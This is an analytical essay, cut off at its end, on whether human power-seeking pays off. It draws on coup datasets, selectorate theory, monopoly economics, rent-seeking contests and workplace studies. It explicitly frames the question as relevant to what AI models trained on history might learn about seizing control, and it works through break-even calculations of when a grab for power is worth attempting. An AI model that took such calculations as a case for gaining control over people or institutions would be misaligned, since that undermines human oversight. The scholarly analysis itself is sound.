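# Does seeking power pay? Evidence from autocrats, coups and monopolies, and what an AI might learn from it

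## What counts as seeking power, and what counts as success

Power-seeking is a deliberate effort to gain or keep more control over people, institutions or markets than one's accepted role gives. Examples include a general who sends tanks to the presidential palace, a president who cancels an election he expects to lose, and a company that sells below cost until its last rival gives up. A politician who wins an election and leaves office when the term ends is not seeking power in this sense, even if they are ambitious.

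Power helps with almost any purpose, since someone who controls an army or a treasury can get more done than someone who does not. Trying to get power may still be unwise, just as most people who buy lottery tickets lose money even though a jackpot would be useful. For a would-be ruler, whether it is wise also depends on his chance of winning, the consequences of losing, which can include prison or death, and the life he could have had by staying out of it.

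Some people read history as showing that seeking power pays. Others see a long list of power-seekers who came to a bad end, and still others think the result depends mostly on where a power-seeker starts and who backs him. The disagreement matters to an officer whom coup plotters have approached, and to a court deciding how worried to be about a price war. It also matters for AI, because language models learn to predict text from a written record in which conquerors and tycoons feature heavily, and what a model learns from that record about seizing control could affect how it acts.

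### Coups, self-coups, exits and dominant firms

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state insiders to unseat the sitting executive. On 18 August 2020, for example, soldiers from a camp outside Bamako, Mali's capital, drove into the city, arrested senior officials and detained President Ibrahim Keïta, who resigned on television around midnight, according to *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023).

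The definition of a coup comes from the political scientists Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. The plotters must be insiders, so the Tanzanian army's removal of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 was not a coup. The overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mossadegh in 1953 was one, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out. The act must be illegal, so it was not a coup when a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. It must also be overt, which excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them as a pretext for repression. The target must be the chief executive, so the Argentine military's action in 1959 does not count, because it forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but left him in office. The definition does not require any deaths, and most coups cause none.

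A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader to extend his term or remove limits on his power. The term spread after 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree. Scholars use many other names for such moves and, according to *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023), agree little on the concept behind them. The count depends heavily on the definition. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts rapid and illegitimate moves by leaders to keep or extend their power and finds 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not quite qualify. Zhu's University of Essex thesis counts only extensions of a leader's term, which it calls autocoups, and finds 83 between 1945 and 2023.

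Some events fit more than one of these categories. *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, classed the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. It did so because its definition includes attempts by people outside the government, and attempts to displace the authority of a legislature as well as a president. Under Powell and Thyne's definition it was neither, since nobody was trying to unseat the sitting president.

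Leaders also differ in how they leave office. A regular exit follows a country's rules and conventions, as when a leader retires, loses an election or reaches a term limit. An irregular exit breaks them, usually by force or the threat of it, as Keïta's did in Mali. President Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger was due to hand over to an elected successor on 2 April 2021, after two terms. Two days before, an air force unit attacked the presidential palace, met heavy fire and fled after half an hour. The handover still went ahead, so his exit was regular.

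In business, the closest equivalent to a ruler is a dominant firm, one with so large a market share that it can set prices or terms with little regard to rivals. Standard Oil, which refined the large majority of American oil at the end of the nineteenth century, is the textbook case. But dominance alone doesn't prove that a firm sought power, because a firm can also become dominant by making a better product more cheaply. Monopoly trials are largely about whether a firm became dominant that way or through a campaign to drive out competitors.

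### Four tests of whether it paid

Success can mean at least four things: that the power-seeker won power, that he kept it, that he was alive and free after losing it, or that he achieved what he wanted it for.

The answers can differ, as they do for Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain until 1975. In July 1936 Franco and other generals rose against the Spanish Republic. The rising did not take Madrid and failed as a coup, but it turned into a civil war, which Franco's side won in 1939. He therefore won power if we measure success over three years. He then kept it for 36 years and died in office of natural causes, so we can't know whether he would have survived losing it.

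Whether Franco achieved his aims is harder to judge. He wanted an authoritarian Spain to outlast him and picked Juan Carlos, the future king, to carry it on. By the end of 1978 Spain had crossed the threshold for democracy that *Introducing Archigos*, a study of political leaders by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, uses. That looks like failure within about three years of his death. An admirer could answer that Franco's first aim was to destroy the Republic and keep the left out of government, and that he managed both for as long as he lived. The verdict depends on which aims one counts. This is a general difficulty, because a ruler's aims are harder to establish than his dates of entry and exit, and researchers often have to guess at them or rely on his speeches.

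It makes more sense to judge each attempt to gain or keep power than a whole career, because the tests can give different answers for different attempts by the same person. Blaise Compaoré took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in 1987 and held it for 27 years. In October 2014 he pushed for a parliamentary vote to lift the limit on his terms. Protesters stormed the National Assembly, and within days he had resigned and left the country under escort (Marshall and Marshall, 2016, *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*). The coup succeeded by the tests of winning and keeping power, but his attempt to extend his rule led to his losing office.

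### Seven days, and other ways to score a coup

Most statistics on coups measure only whether the plotters won, and by a low standard. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The rule goes back to the political scientist William Thompson, who in 1973 asked whether the new ruling arrangement lasted a week. It is meant to avoid counting as successes cases like the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days before it collapsed.

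Powell and Thyne admit that the week is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered a rule with more basis in theory, which counts a coup as successful if it installs a government the conspirators chose, but rejected it because it assumes that plotters always want to rule. Some plotters say they only want to remove a bad leader, and a few appear to be sincere. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, the coup leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing. Since nobody can reliably judge plotters' motives, a count of days is at least something researchers can check. The wording on their data page now also allows for control by the plotters' agents.

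Other researchers use different thresholds. Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for a month, so an officer whom rivals overthrow after ten days counts as a failure, though he would count as a success under a one-week minimum. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) sets no minimum period. It counts a coup as successful if the leader loses power during the event and as failed if the leader survives it, even when the attempt starts a rebellion that ousts him later.

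In the same appendix, 40 of 78 successful coups against autocratic regimes between 1970 and 2006 replaced only the leader, and the other 38 brought down the whole regime. This distinction is about as close as coup data come to testing whether plotters achieved their aims. An officer who wanted to end a regime but only replaced its leader has won something, though perhaps not what he risked his life for.

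### Where the evidence comes from

The main source on rulers is Archigos, a dataset of the effective leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, with about 3,000 spells in office. An effective leader is the person who actually held power, so Archigos lists Rafael Trujillo as leader of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, when someone else was formally president. Goemans and colleagues recorded how each leader entered and left office, separating natural deaths and removals by foreign states from other exits. They also classified each leader's post-exit fate as no punishment, exile, prison or death. Refuge in an embassy counts as exile and house arrest as prison. If a leader suffered several punishments, only the most severe is recorded.

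They stop looking after one year because they want to tie any punishment to what the leader did in office. The cut-off misses later punishments, so the data list Augusto Pinochet of Chile as unpunished, even though British police arrested him in 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency.

Three datasets cover coups:

- Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events, threw out whatever they could not verify or did not regard as a coup, added a few new cases and ended with 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. They have updated the list since. Self-coups are not in it, because there the challenge comes from the leader himself.
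- The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. It is larger mainly because its definition is wider, and 281 of the events are conspiracies that somebody stopped before the plotters acted. The Cline Center also codes who started each coup and what became of the deposed leader.
- Colpus, which Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced, adds who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they stood to the regime they attacked.

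Economists study firms using long-run business records, such as rankings of the largest companies at successive dates, market shares by industry and the files of monopoly lawsuits. The court files matter because a ranking can show that a firm stayed on top for fifty years but not how it got there.

### When is it worth trying?

All of these records concern outcomes, but a power-seeker has to decide before the outcome is known. A simple rule from decision theory connects the two. Let W be the value of winning, F the value of failing, A the value of not trying, and p the chance of success. Someone who tries gets W with probability p and F with probability 1 − p, so on average trying beats not trying if

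pW + (1 − p)F > A.

Rearranging gives p(W − F) > A − F. As long as winning is better than failing, both sides can be divided by W − F, which leaves the break-even chance of success:

p* = (A − F) / (W − F).

Trying is better than not trying only if p is above the break-even chance, p*. That chance depends only on how far A, the value of not trying, lies along the scale from F (failure) to W (victory), so the units do not matter. If A is halfway between F and W, p* is one half.

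| Situation | W | F | A | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing is as bad as winning is good | 10 | −10 | 0 | 50% |
| Failing is three times as bad | 10 | −30 | 0 | 75% |
| Not trying is dangerous as well | 10 | −10 | −5 | 25% |
| Not trying is comfortable | 10 | −10 | 5 | 75% |

For coups, F is usually severe. Plotters who fail face prison, exile or death, and sometimes their families suffer too, as *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out. Several officers accused over the 2021 coup attempt in Niger were in prison a year later. For a firm that starts a price war, F may be only a few years of losses.

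People tend to forget about A, the outcome of not trying. Between 1908 and 1915, one president of Haiti after another ended up in exile, in prison or dead, the last of them killed by a mob that dragged him out of the French legation. Goemans and colleagues ask why anyone would want such a job. Part of their answer is that a contender who stayed out of power also risked persecution by whoever held it. For a man who expects to be killed in the next purge, A can be as low as F, the outcome of failing. His break-even chance is then zero, and any plot looks worth trying. A well-paid general in a stable democracy, or a firm making good profits alongside its rivals, has a high A and needs much better odds.

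W is easy to overestimate, because winning is only the first of the four tests. Suppose that a long and safe reign is worth 20, but that half of those who seize power soon lose it and end up at −10. Then W is the average of the two, 5. With F at −10 and A at 0, this raises the break-even chance of winning from 33% to 67%. An officer who considers only the long reign will take gambles with chances between those two figures, which he should refuse.

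The chance of success, p, is also hard to estimate. Roughly half of recorded coup attempts succeed, but the odds are probably worse for people who haven't tried, because people mostly attempt coups when they expect to win and some failures are never recorded. The rule also counts only the power-seeker's own gains and losses. A coup can greatly benefit the colonel who leads it and be a disaster for everyone he goes on to rule.

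## The case that taking power pays

Some political scientists think bad rulers last because what is good for a ruler is often bad for the country. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues try to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others preside over corruption and war and stay. They argue that a ruler survives by satisfying the people who could remove him, and that when those people are few, spending money on everyone else does little to keep him in office.

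This is called selectorate theory. Its proponents don't admire dictators, and they say they want to improve how countries are governed, but their theory is the most fully worked-out argument that power is worth holding and possible to keep.

### Why rulers want few supporters and many substitutes

The theory describes a political system with two numbers. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. (W here is a number of people, not the value of winning in the break-even rule.) In a direct presidential election, S is roughly all adults and W is about half of them. In a dictatorship that holds rigged elections, S may be millions and W a handful of generals and officials. In a 2011 Carnegie Council talk, *The Dictator's Handbook*, Smith put the number of people who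 mattered in North Korea at seven or eight.

Leaders can spend money on public goods that benefit everybody, such as courts and national defence, or on private goods that go only to supporters, such as bribes and padded contracts. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, imagine a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same. Leaders who need few supporters therefore tend to buy loyalty with favours, while those who need many have to provide things that most people want.

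But the leader doesn't have to hand over the whole $1,000. Suppose a challenger approaches one of her ten supporters. He can offer to empty the treasury in his first year, which comes to $100 a head. He can't credibly offer a place in his coalition after that, because once in power he will want people he likes and trusts around him, and nobody knows yet who they will be. In the model, a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of keeping a place. The sitting leader has already picked her favourites, so they can expect her to keep paying them.

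A simplified version of the model, with private goods only, shows how much this saves her. Let g be what she pays each supporter per year, and assume that the challenger would pay the same once he had settled in. Suppose also that supporters care as much about this year as about all later years together. Staying loyal is then worth 2g. Defecting is worth $100 now plus a W/S chance of g later. She keeps their loyalty if

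2g ≥ 100 + (W/S)g,

so the least she can pay is g = 100 / (2 − W/S).

| Selectorate (S), with W = 10 | Defector's chance of keeping a place | Payment to each supporter | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $67 | $333 |
| 100 | 10% | $53 | $474 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $50 | $497 |

The leader needs ten supporters in every row, but she can pay them less when they are easier to replace. She can also pay patient supporters less now, because they have more to lose from being left out of the next coalition. If later years count nine times as much as this one, the leader in the bottom row can pay about $10 each and keep about $899.

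This gives dictators a reason to hold elections they don't intend to lose. When any citizen could in principle join the inner circle, its members know they can be replaced. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reduce the theory to five rules for staying in power: rulers should depend on as few people as possible, draw them from a large pool, tax everyone else heavily, pay their supporters well, and never help the public at their supporters' expense. Smith's example of the fourth rule was Robert Mugabe, who ruined Zimbabwe's economy but always paid the army's senior officers. The army eventually removed him in 2017, when he was 93 and had been in power for 37 years.

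### What the authors found on tenure

According to the 2002 paper, autocrats stay in office about twice as long on average as democratic leaders, and those who get through the first few years often stay until old age or illness. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with the Archigos data on leaders. For rulers with the smallest coalitions, the risk of removal after five years was less than a sixth of what it had been in the first month. For leaders with the largest coalitions, it fell by only 4%. A larger selectorate also helped leaders survive, as the theory predicts.

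A small coalition gave rulers no statistically significant advantage at the start of their rule, so only those who last long enough benefit from it. A small-coalition ruler's risk of removal fell by about half when revenue that doesn't depend on taxing citizens rose by 10% of national income. Each extra year of age raised his risk by about 4%, perhaps because supporters doubt that an old ruler will live long enough to pay them.

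Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, explain why a ruler's early years are so dangerous. A new ruler takes power with whatever help he can get and learns only gradually whom he trusts. His supporters know that he may drop them, so they defect easily and he must offer them larger rewards to stay. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet in 1959, two had left by the end of the year and four more left in 1960. Castro's government also executed several of his close associates from the revolution. Supporters who survive such a reshuffle feel safer, so the ruler can keep their loyalty with smaller rewards. In this version of the theory, the risks of a coup and of a mass uprising both fall the longer a ruler stays in power.

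All this makes holding power look very attractive, but it gives someone without power much less reason to try to take it. In the 2002 model, the sitting leader always beats the challenger because her supporters' fear of exclusion stops them from defecting. The same fear lets her underpay them, so what makes the job more attractive also makes it harder to get. Helping someone else seize power looks even worse, since he may replace his helpers first.

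### The dispute over the statistics

The evidence for the theory included many statistical tests. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) challenged those tests, pointing out that the measure of coalition size, W, comes from the same data as standard measures of democracy and correlates strongly with them. That makes it hard to tell whether coalition size matters by itself or only because democracies have large coalitions.

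The original analysis controlled for democracy to address this, but in an unusual way. It first estimated how much of each country's democracy score W and S could predict, then controlled only for the remainder. This attributes to W any effect it shares with democracy. Clarke and Stone showed that the estimated effect of W is then the same as if democracy had been left out.

When Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results with the correction, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. Governments with larger coalitions, for instance, spent more in the original analysis but less in the corrected one. Clarke and Stone also judged the original estimate that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy to be more than four times too high.

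Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the critics' objection to the method but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the parts of democracy not already included in W, their measure of coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted effect, with statistical significance, on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

Both sides tested what governments provide, such as schools, health and civil liberties, not leaders' tenure, so their exchange did not address the claim that small-coalition rulers become very secure. But the evidence for that claim has a similar weakness. The tenure study scores coalition size by whether a regime is non-military, whether it has competing parties, and how openly and competitively it chooses its leaders, so a low score comes close to describing a dictatorship. The study is good evidence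 that dictators who survive their early years become hard to remove, but weaker evidence that coalition size is the reason, since dictators also differ from elected leaders in having secret police and no term limits.

### The monopolist's version

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think companies work the same way. In the 2011 talk, Bueno de Mesquita asked why big banks kept paying huge bonuses after taxpayers had rescued them. He answered that directors and senior managers can remove a bank's chief executive, but taxpayers can't. That explains how a boss keeps power within a firm. The case for a firm dominating its market is simpler and rests on monopoly profits.

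Suppose buyers will take Q units of a product at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. If many firms compete, they undercut one another until the price reaches 20. Buyers then take 80 units, and no firm makes a profit beyond the normal return on investment, which the cost already includes. A single seller earns 80 − Q on each unit, or (80 − Q)Q in all, which is largest when Q is 40. The monopolist therefore charges 60, sells half as much as the competing firms did, and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600.

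Buyers lose more than the monopolist gains. Under competition they get 3,200 of value beyond what they pay, and under monopoly only 800. Of the 2,400 they lose, the monopolist takes 1,600. The other 800 disappears because some people who would have paid more than the product costs to make no longer buy it. The monopolist is better off with a large share of a smaller total, like Smith's dictator, who would rather decide who eats than have a larger economy in which people could feed themselves.

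Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data company Palantir, tells founders to aim for monopoly. In *Competition Is for Losers*, a 2014 essay in *The Wall Street Journal*, he argues that all happy companies are different because "each one earns a monopoly by solving a unique problem", and that all failed companies are alike because they did not escape competition. American airlines, he notes, create hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year, yet in 2012 they made only 37 cents per passenger on an average one-way fare of $178. Google took in far less money than the airlines but kept about a fifth of its revenue as profit. Thiel advises founders to dominate a small market first and expand from there, as Amazon did when it started with books.

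Thiel defines a monopolist as a firm so good at what it does that no other firm can offer a close substitute. He excludes firms that become monopolies through illegal bullying or government favours. Much of what he recommends is therefore not power-seeking.

His comparison also makes monopoly look better than it often is. As Mises Wire's *Peter Thiel on Monopoly and Competition* points out, the "competition" he attacks is the textbook kind, in which tiny identical firms earn nothing. Most real firms are somewhere between that and monopoly. In the example above, a firm that shared the market with one equal rival would earn about 711 in the standard model in which each firm chooses how much to produce. Getting rid of the rival would then add about 889 to its profit, not 1,600, before subtracting the cost of the fight.

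### Pursuing power at work

Jeffrey Pfeffer, who teaches organisational behaviour at Stanford's business school, argues that seeking power benefits individuals. In *Power* (2010) and *7 Rules of Power* (2022), he says people are wrong to expect good work alone to be rewarded. In his account, those who get ahead get noticed by powerful people, build large networks, flatter their bosses, act more confident than they feel, worry less about being liked and sometimes break rules. His last rule is that success excuses almost everything, because others want to be close to powerful people and tend to forget how they got their power.

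Pfeffer draws on the careers of executives and politicians, and on research in psychology and management. One study he cites found that supervisors gave better ratings to clerical workers they had supported hiring, which suggests that a boss's support can matter as well as performance. In another, the psychologist Gerald Ferris and colleagues measured "political skill", or how well people read and influence others at work, and found that school administrators and branch managers who had more of it got better ratings. Pfeffer also cites the psychologists McClelland and Burnham, who found in the 1970s that managers who wanted power did better than those who mainly wanted to be liked.

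These studies support a milder claim than the title of the last rule. They show that influence matters in organisations and that some people are better at getting it. But being good at office politics isn't the same as grabbing for power, and part of what Ferris measures is the ability to seem sincere. McClelland and Burnham's best managers wanted power mainly for the good of the organisation and kept their own ambitions under control. The career stories are closer to what Pfeffer means, but they are mostly about people who succeeded, because managers who broke the rules and lost their jobs early are unlikely to appear in a book about power.

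### What the view predicts

If taking power pays, coup plotters should win more often than they need to break even. For an officer who could lose as much as he could gain, that means more than half the time. Most winners should also hold on to power for years. Selectorate theory also predicts that coups will threaten new rulers most, along with those who are ill or short of money. *Coups* (2025), which extends the theory, predicts them where the coalition is small or middling. As a small coalition grows, each member's share at first shrinks, and only later does the ruler have to spend more on them all.

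The theory predicts that rulers with few essential supporters will stay in office longer than those with many, and that their risk of removal will fall over time. A self-coup that frees a leader from parliament and voters should lengthen his time in office. But he benefits overall only if he also has a reasonable chance of leaving office alive and free, which the theory's figures on tenure do not measure.

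If dominating a market pays, firms that win most of one should still have most of it a decade or two later, with correspondingly high profits. If aggression also pays, firms that drove out their rivals should have earned back what it cost them to do so.

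## The case that it usually does not pay

Greek writers were arguing in the fourth century BC about whether tyrants enjoy their power. In *Hiero*, Xenophon imagines a conversation, set around 474 BC, between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse. Simonides assumes that a tyrant has a better life than other people. Hiero replies that he fears crowds, being alone, and even the guards he needs. Praise gives him no pleasure because he suspects it is flattery. He says he can't retire, since he could never repay everyone he has robbed.

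Plato makes a similar argument in Book IX of the *Republic*, where he says that every tyrant lives like a slave owner cut off from his city. A rich man with fifty slaves is safe at home because the whole city would come to his aid. If a god moved his household to a desert with no other free people in it, he would have to flatter his slaves and make them promises in order to stay alive.

These portraits of miserable tyrants prove little, because the men who wrote them disliked tyranny. Xenophon's Simonides isn't convinced and tells Hiero that he would be happier if he ruled better. The real Hiero kept power until he died in about 467 BC, though the Syracusans drove out his brother and successor within a year or so. But both writers noticed that a ruler can't tell who is loyal, and economists later worked out the consequences.

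### The dictator's dilemma

The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing and often entered competitions. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) recounts that the Greek cities that held these competitions began sending him every prize, and that Nero concluded only the Greeks knew how to listen. A ruler who can punish people for booing can't tell whether their applause is sincere. The more his subjects fear him, the less they tell him, and the less he knows about who might turn on him. Wintrobe, an economist, called this the dictator's dilemma and concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

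Even when nobody rebels, a leader who can't tell how patient her supporters are has to overpay some of them. In the earlier example, the leader with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 could keep an impatient supporter for about $50 and a patient one for about $10. If she had five of each and knew which were which, she would need about $300. But the patient ones gain by pretending to be impatient, so to be safe she has to pay all ten of them $50, or about $500 in total.

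But fear also protects a ruler. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models both effects. In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. The public always cheers a popular ruler. It sometimes cheers an unpopular one out of fear, and does so more often in a more repressive regime. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always stops a challenge, and it costs him less in a more repressive regime, where the forces are already on the payroll. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition may challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

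The numbers below are for a hypothetical case in which the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, power is worth 100 to either side, and mounting a challenge subtracts 50 from the opposition's payoff.

| Repression | Unpopular rulers who still get cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens after cheers | Chance of keeping power | Average value to the ruler |
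|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 68% | 90 | Nobody challenges him | 100% | 50 |
| Medium | 60% | 42% | 70 | He gambles and the opposition challenges | 58% | 38 |
| High | 90% | 32% | 20 | He mobilises | 100% | 80 |

A ruler who gets no cheers knows that he is unpopular and mobilises in all three cases. The worst position is the middle one, where cheers mean little but calling out the security forces still has serious drawbacks. Gehlbach and colleagues think Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, gambled in that position and lost. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He looked shocked when the crowd jeered him, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

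So Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't always hold, because a ruler who is repressive enough can be ignorant and still safe. But he is safe only if the security forces obey him, and in Romania the army changed sides the day after the speech.

### The people closest to the ruler

In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock wrote that "in a real sense a dictator lives in a state of nature". He thought the main danger to a ruler came from the ruler's own officials. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) reconstructs his reasoning. An ordinary citizen has little reason to join an uprising, because he would take a large personal risk, hardly change its chances, and get the better government anyway if it succeeded without him. A senior official can affect the outcome, and he can expect a good post in the next government or even the top job.

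Fellow officers overthrew several military rulers in the 1970s. Yakubu Gowon of Nigeria lost power in 1975 to colleagues who found him indecisive and complained that he no longer consulted them, according to *The Politics of Dictatorship*. In Ghana in 1978, Ignatius Acheampong's own chief of staff, Frederick Akuffo, arrested him and took his place. Junior officers overthrew Akuffo the following June, and both men were executed by firing squad before the month ended.

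Selectorate theory reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same inner circle, that its members stay loyal because they fear losing their places under a new leader. That fear is effective at keeping an official loyal if he would only be helping a challenger, but much less so if he could take over himself, as Akuffo did.

In a passage from *Autocracy* that Econlib (2009) reproduces, Tullock compares a dictator's court to the stock market, where obvious bargains don't last because other buyers see them too. The dictator probably knows as much about his immediate subordinates as anyone does, so if one of them seems well placed to overthrow him, the dictator is probably about to get rid of that person.

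Tullock's view of what dictators know is hard to reconcile with Wintrobe's, in which the dictator knows very little about the people around him. If Tullock is right, dictators are safer and plotting against them is too risky to be worthwhile. If Wintrobe is right, plotters have better odds, but whoever wins is as insecure as the dictator he replaced.

Tullock also underestimated crowds. Apolte points out that people may protest simply to express themselves, and that each person who joins makes it safer for the next. A protest can then grow into a revolution that hardly anyone planned. But Apolte agrees with Tullock that how badly a regime treats its people doesn't predict whether they will revolt. A quiet population is therefore weak evidence that a ruler is safe.

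### Why a large prize can be a poor bet

Even a ruler who would be safe in power has to win it first, usually against rivals. Tullock devised the standard model of such fights, the rent-seeking contest. Each rival spends money or effort that he can't get back, and one of them wins the prize. A rival's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending, as in a lottery where people can buy as many tickets as they like.

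Suppose that n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. If one of them spends x and the others spend y between them, he expects to gain

Vx / (x + y) − x.

He should keep spending until one more unit buys an extra chance of winning worth exactly one unit, which happens when

Vy / (x + y)² = 1.

Because the rivals are alike, they all spend the same amount, so y = (n − 1)x. Each therefore spends V(n − 1)/n² for a 1/n chance of the prize, and his expected gain, net of spending, is V/n².

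Let V be 1,600, the monopoly profit in the earlier example.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 10 | 144 | 1,440 | 16 |

With four rivals, the winner gains 1,300 and the other three lose 300 each. If all four had agreed to spend almost nothing, each would have kept the same chance of winning, with an expected gain of 400, but any of them could have done better by secretly spending more.

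In this version, each of the four rivals gains 100 on average, so competing is just worth it. A starting cost can change that. If each rival first had to pay 150 to raise a militia, each would lose 50 on average. If only three entered, each could expect to gain about 28.

The calculation assumes that the rivals are equally able, know what the prize is worth and care only about their average gain. The result changes a lot when those assumptions fail. If there are two rivals and one's spending counts three times as much as the other's, each spends 300, but the stronger expects to gain 900 and the weaker 100. The result also changes if the biggest spender always wins. Equal rivals then spend, on average, the whole value of the prize between them and expect to gain nothing.

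Losers may be punished on top of losing the money they spent. Suppose the punishment is as bad as losing another 400. Four rivals would then each spend more to avoid losing (375) and end up 275 worse off on average. At most two rivals could enter and both expect to gain. This version is closer to a coup, where the losers may go to prison.

People usually spend even more than the model predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 laboratory experiments in which people competed for money. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than predicted, and the median excess was 72%. At that rate, the four rivals for 1,600 would spend 516 each, or 2,064 in total, and would lose 116 each on average. In several of the experiments, participants lost money on average.

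Part of the reason seems to be that people like winning. In one experiment, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero. Someone who enjoys winning that much may not regret the money. Others probably made mistakes. Spending also depended on how much participants had available. In groups of four competing for a prize of 120, the model predicts spending of 22.5 each. Participants spent 29.3 on average when they had 60 available, but only 21.0 when they had 40.

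The 72% may therefore not apply to generals or companies, who risk their own money and sometimes their lives. They may calculate more carefully than students in a laboratory, but they may also overrate themselves. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that, in theory, overconfidence brings more rivals into a contest and can push their total spending above the value of the prize.

### High profits attract inventors

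The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that a firm that wins a monopoly can't count on keeping it. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that the competition that matters most comes from new products, new methods of production and new ways of organising a business. These can destroy an established firm even if it has no conventional rivals, a process he called "creative destruction". High profits encourage this competition, because outsiders see how much they could earn by doing the job better or making the product unnecessary.

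Suppose someone finds a way to make the monopolist's product for 10 instead of 20. The monopolist could use the invention to raise its yearly profit from 1,600 to 2,025, a gain of 425. An outsider could use it to charge just under 20, take all 80 customers who will pay that price, and earn about 800. The outsider has the stronger incentive to innovate because it has no existing profits to lose, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962.

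If the monopolist foresees the invention, it can outbid the outsider and buy the patent or the whole company, because it will earn 2,025 if it owns the invention and nothing if the outsider uses it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. This strategy works less well when many inventions are possible, or when nobody inside the firm recognises the dangerous one.

Schumpeter thought that temporary monopoly profits paid for innovation and that large firms were often good at it. His argument leaves open how long those profits last, which matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to fight for dominance. In the earlier example, getting rid of an equal rival added about 889 a year to profits. If there is a 10% chance each year that an invention will end those extra profits, they last ten years on average, and it is worth spending up to about 8,900 on the fight. If the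 chance is 50%, they last two years on average, and the limit falls to about 1,800.

### Fourteen years after business school

Pfeffer's case that pursuing power pays at work relied heavily on the careers of people who had succeeded. In *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) instead started with people who had filled in personality questionnaires as undergraduates or business students at American universities. They contacted them in 2018, about 14 years later on average.

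The first study had 457 participants, who reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The second had 214, and 540 of their coworkers also rated the participants' influence and described their behavior. The studies focused on disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish.

Disagreeable students did not end up with more power in either study. Being one standard deviation more disagreeable raised power by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations in one study and 0.02 in the other, and neither effect differed significantly from zero. The same difference in being outgoing and assertive raised power by about 0.25 standard deviations in both. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones, and disagreeable people had no advantage even in workplaces with a combative culture.

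The coworkers' reports suggest why. People who intimidated others tended to have somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21), but so did people who were helpful and considerate (0.36). Disagreeable people intimidated others more and helped them less, and the effects on their power roughly cancelled out.

Pfeffer's defenders can fairly reply that the behaviour most strongly correlated with power (0.49) was what Anderson and colleagues call political behaviour, such as building alliances with influential people. That is much of what Pfeffer recommends, and disagreeable people did no more of it than others. His readers could also be intimidating when it helps and generous the rest of the time, and a study of lasting personality traits can't rule out that this strategy works.

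The behaviour findings are weaker evidence than the personality findings because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. People may build alliances with influential colleagues because they already have a powerful job. The participants were about 38 on average, too young for most to have reached the top of a large organisation. The researchers also did not test whether aggression helps people keep power. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly address electoral politics, although he expects alliances to matter there too.

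The result also gives only limited support to the view that seeking power doesn't pay, because overall, disagreeable people reached powerful positions about as often as everyone else.

### What this view predicts

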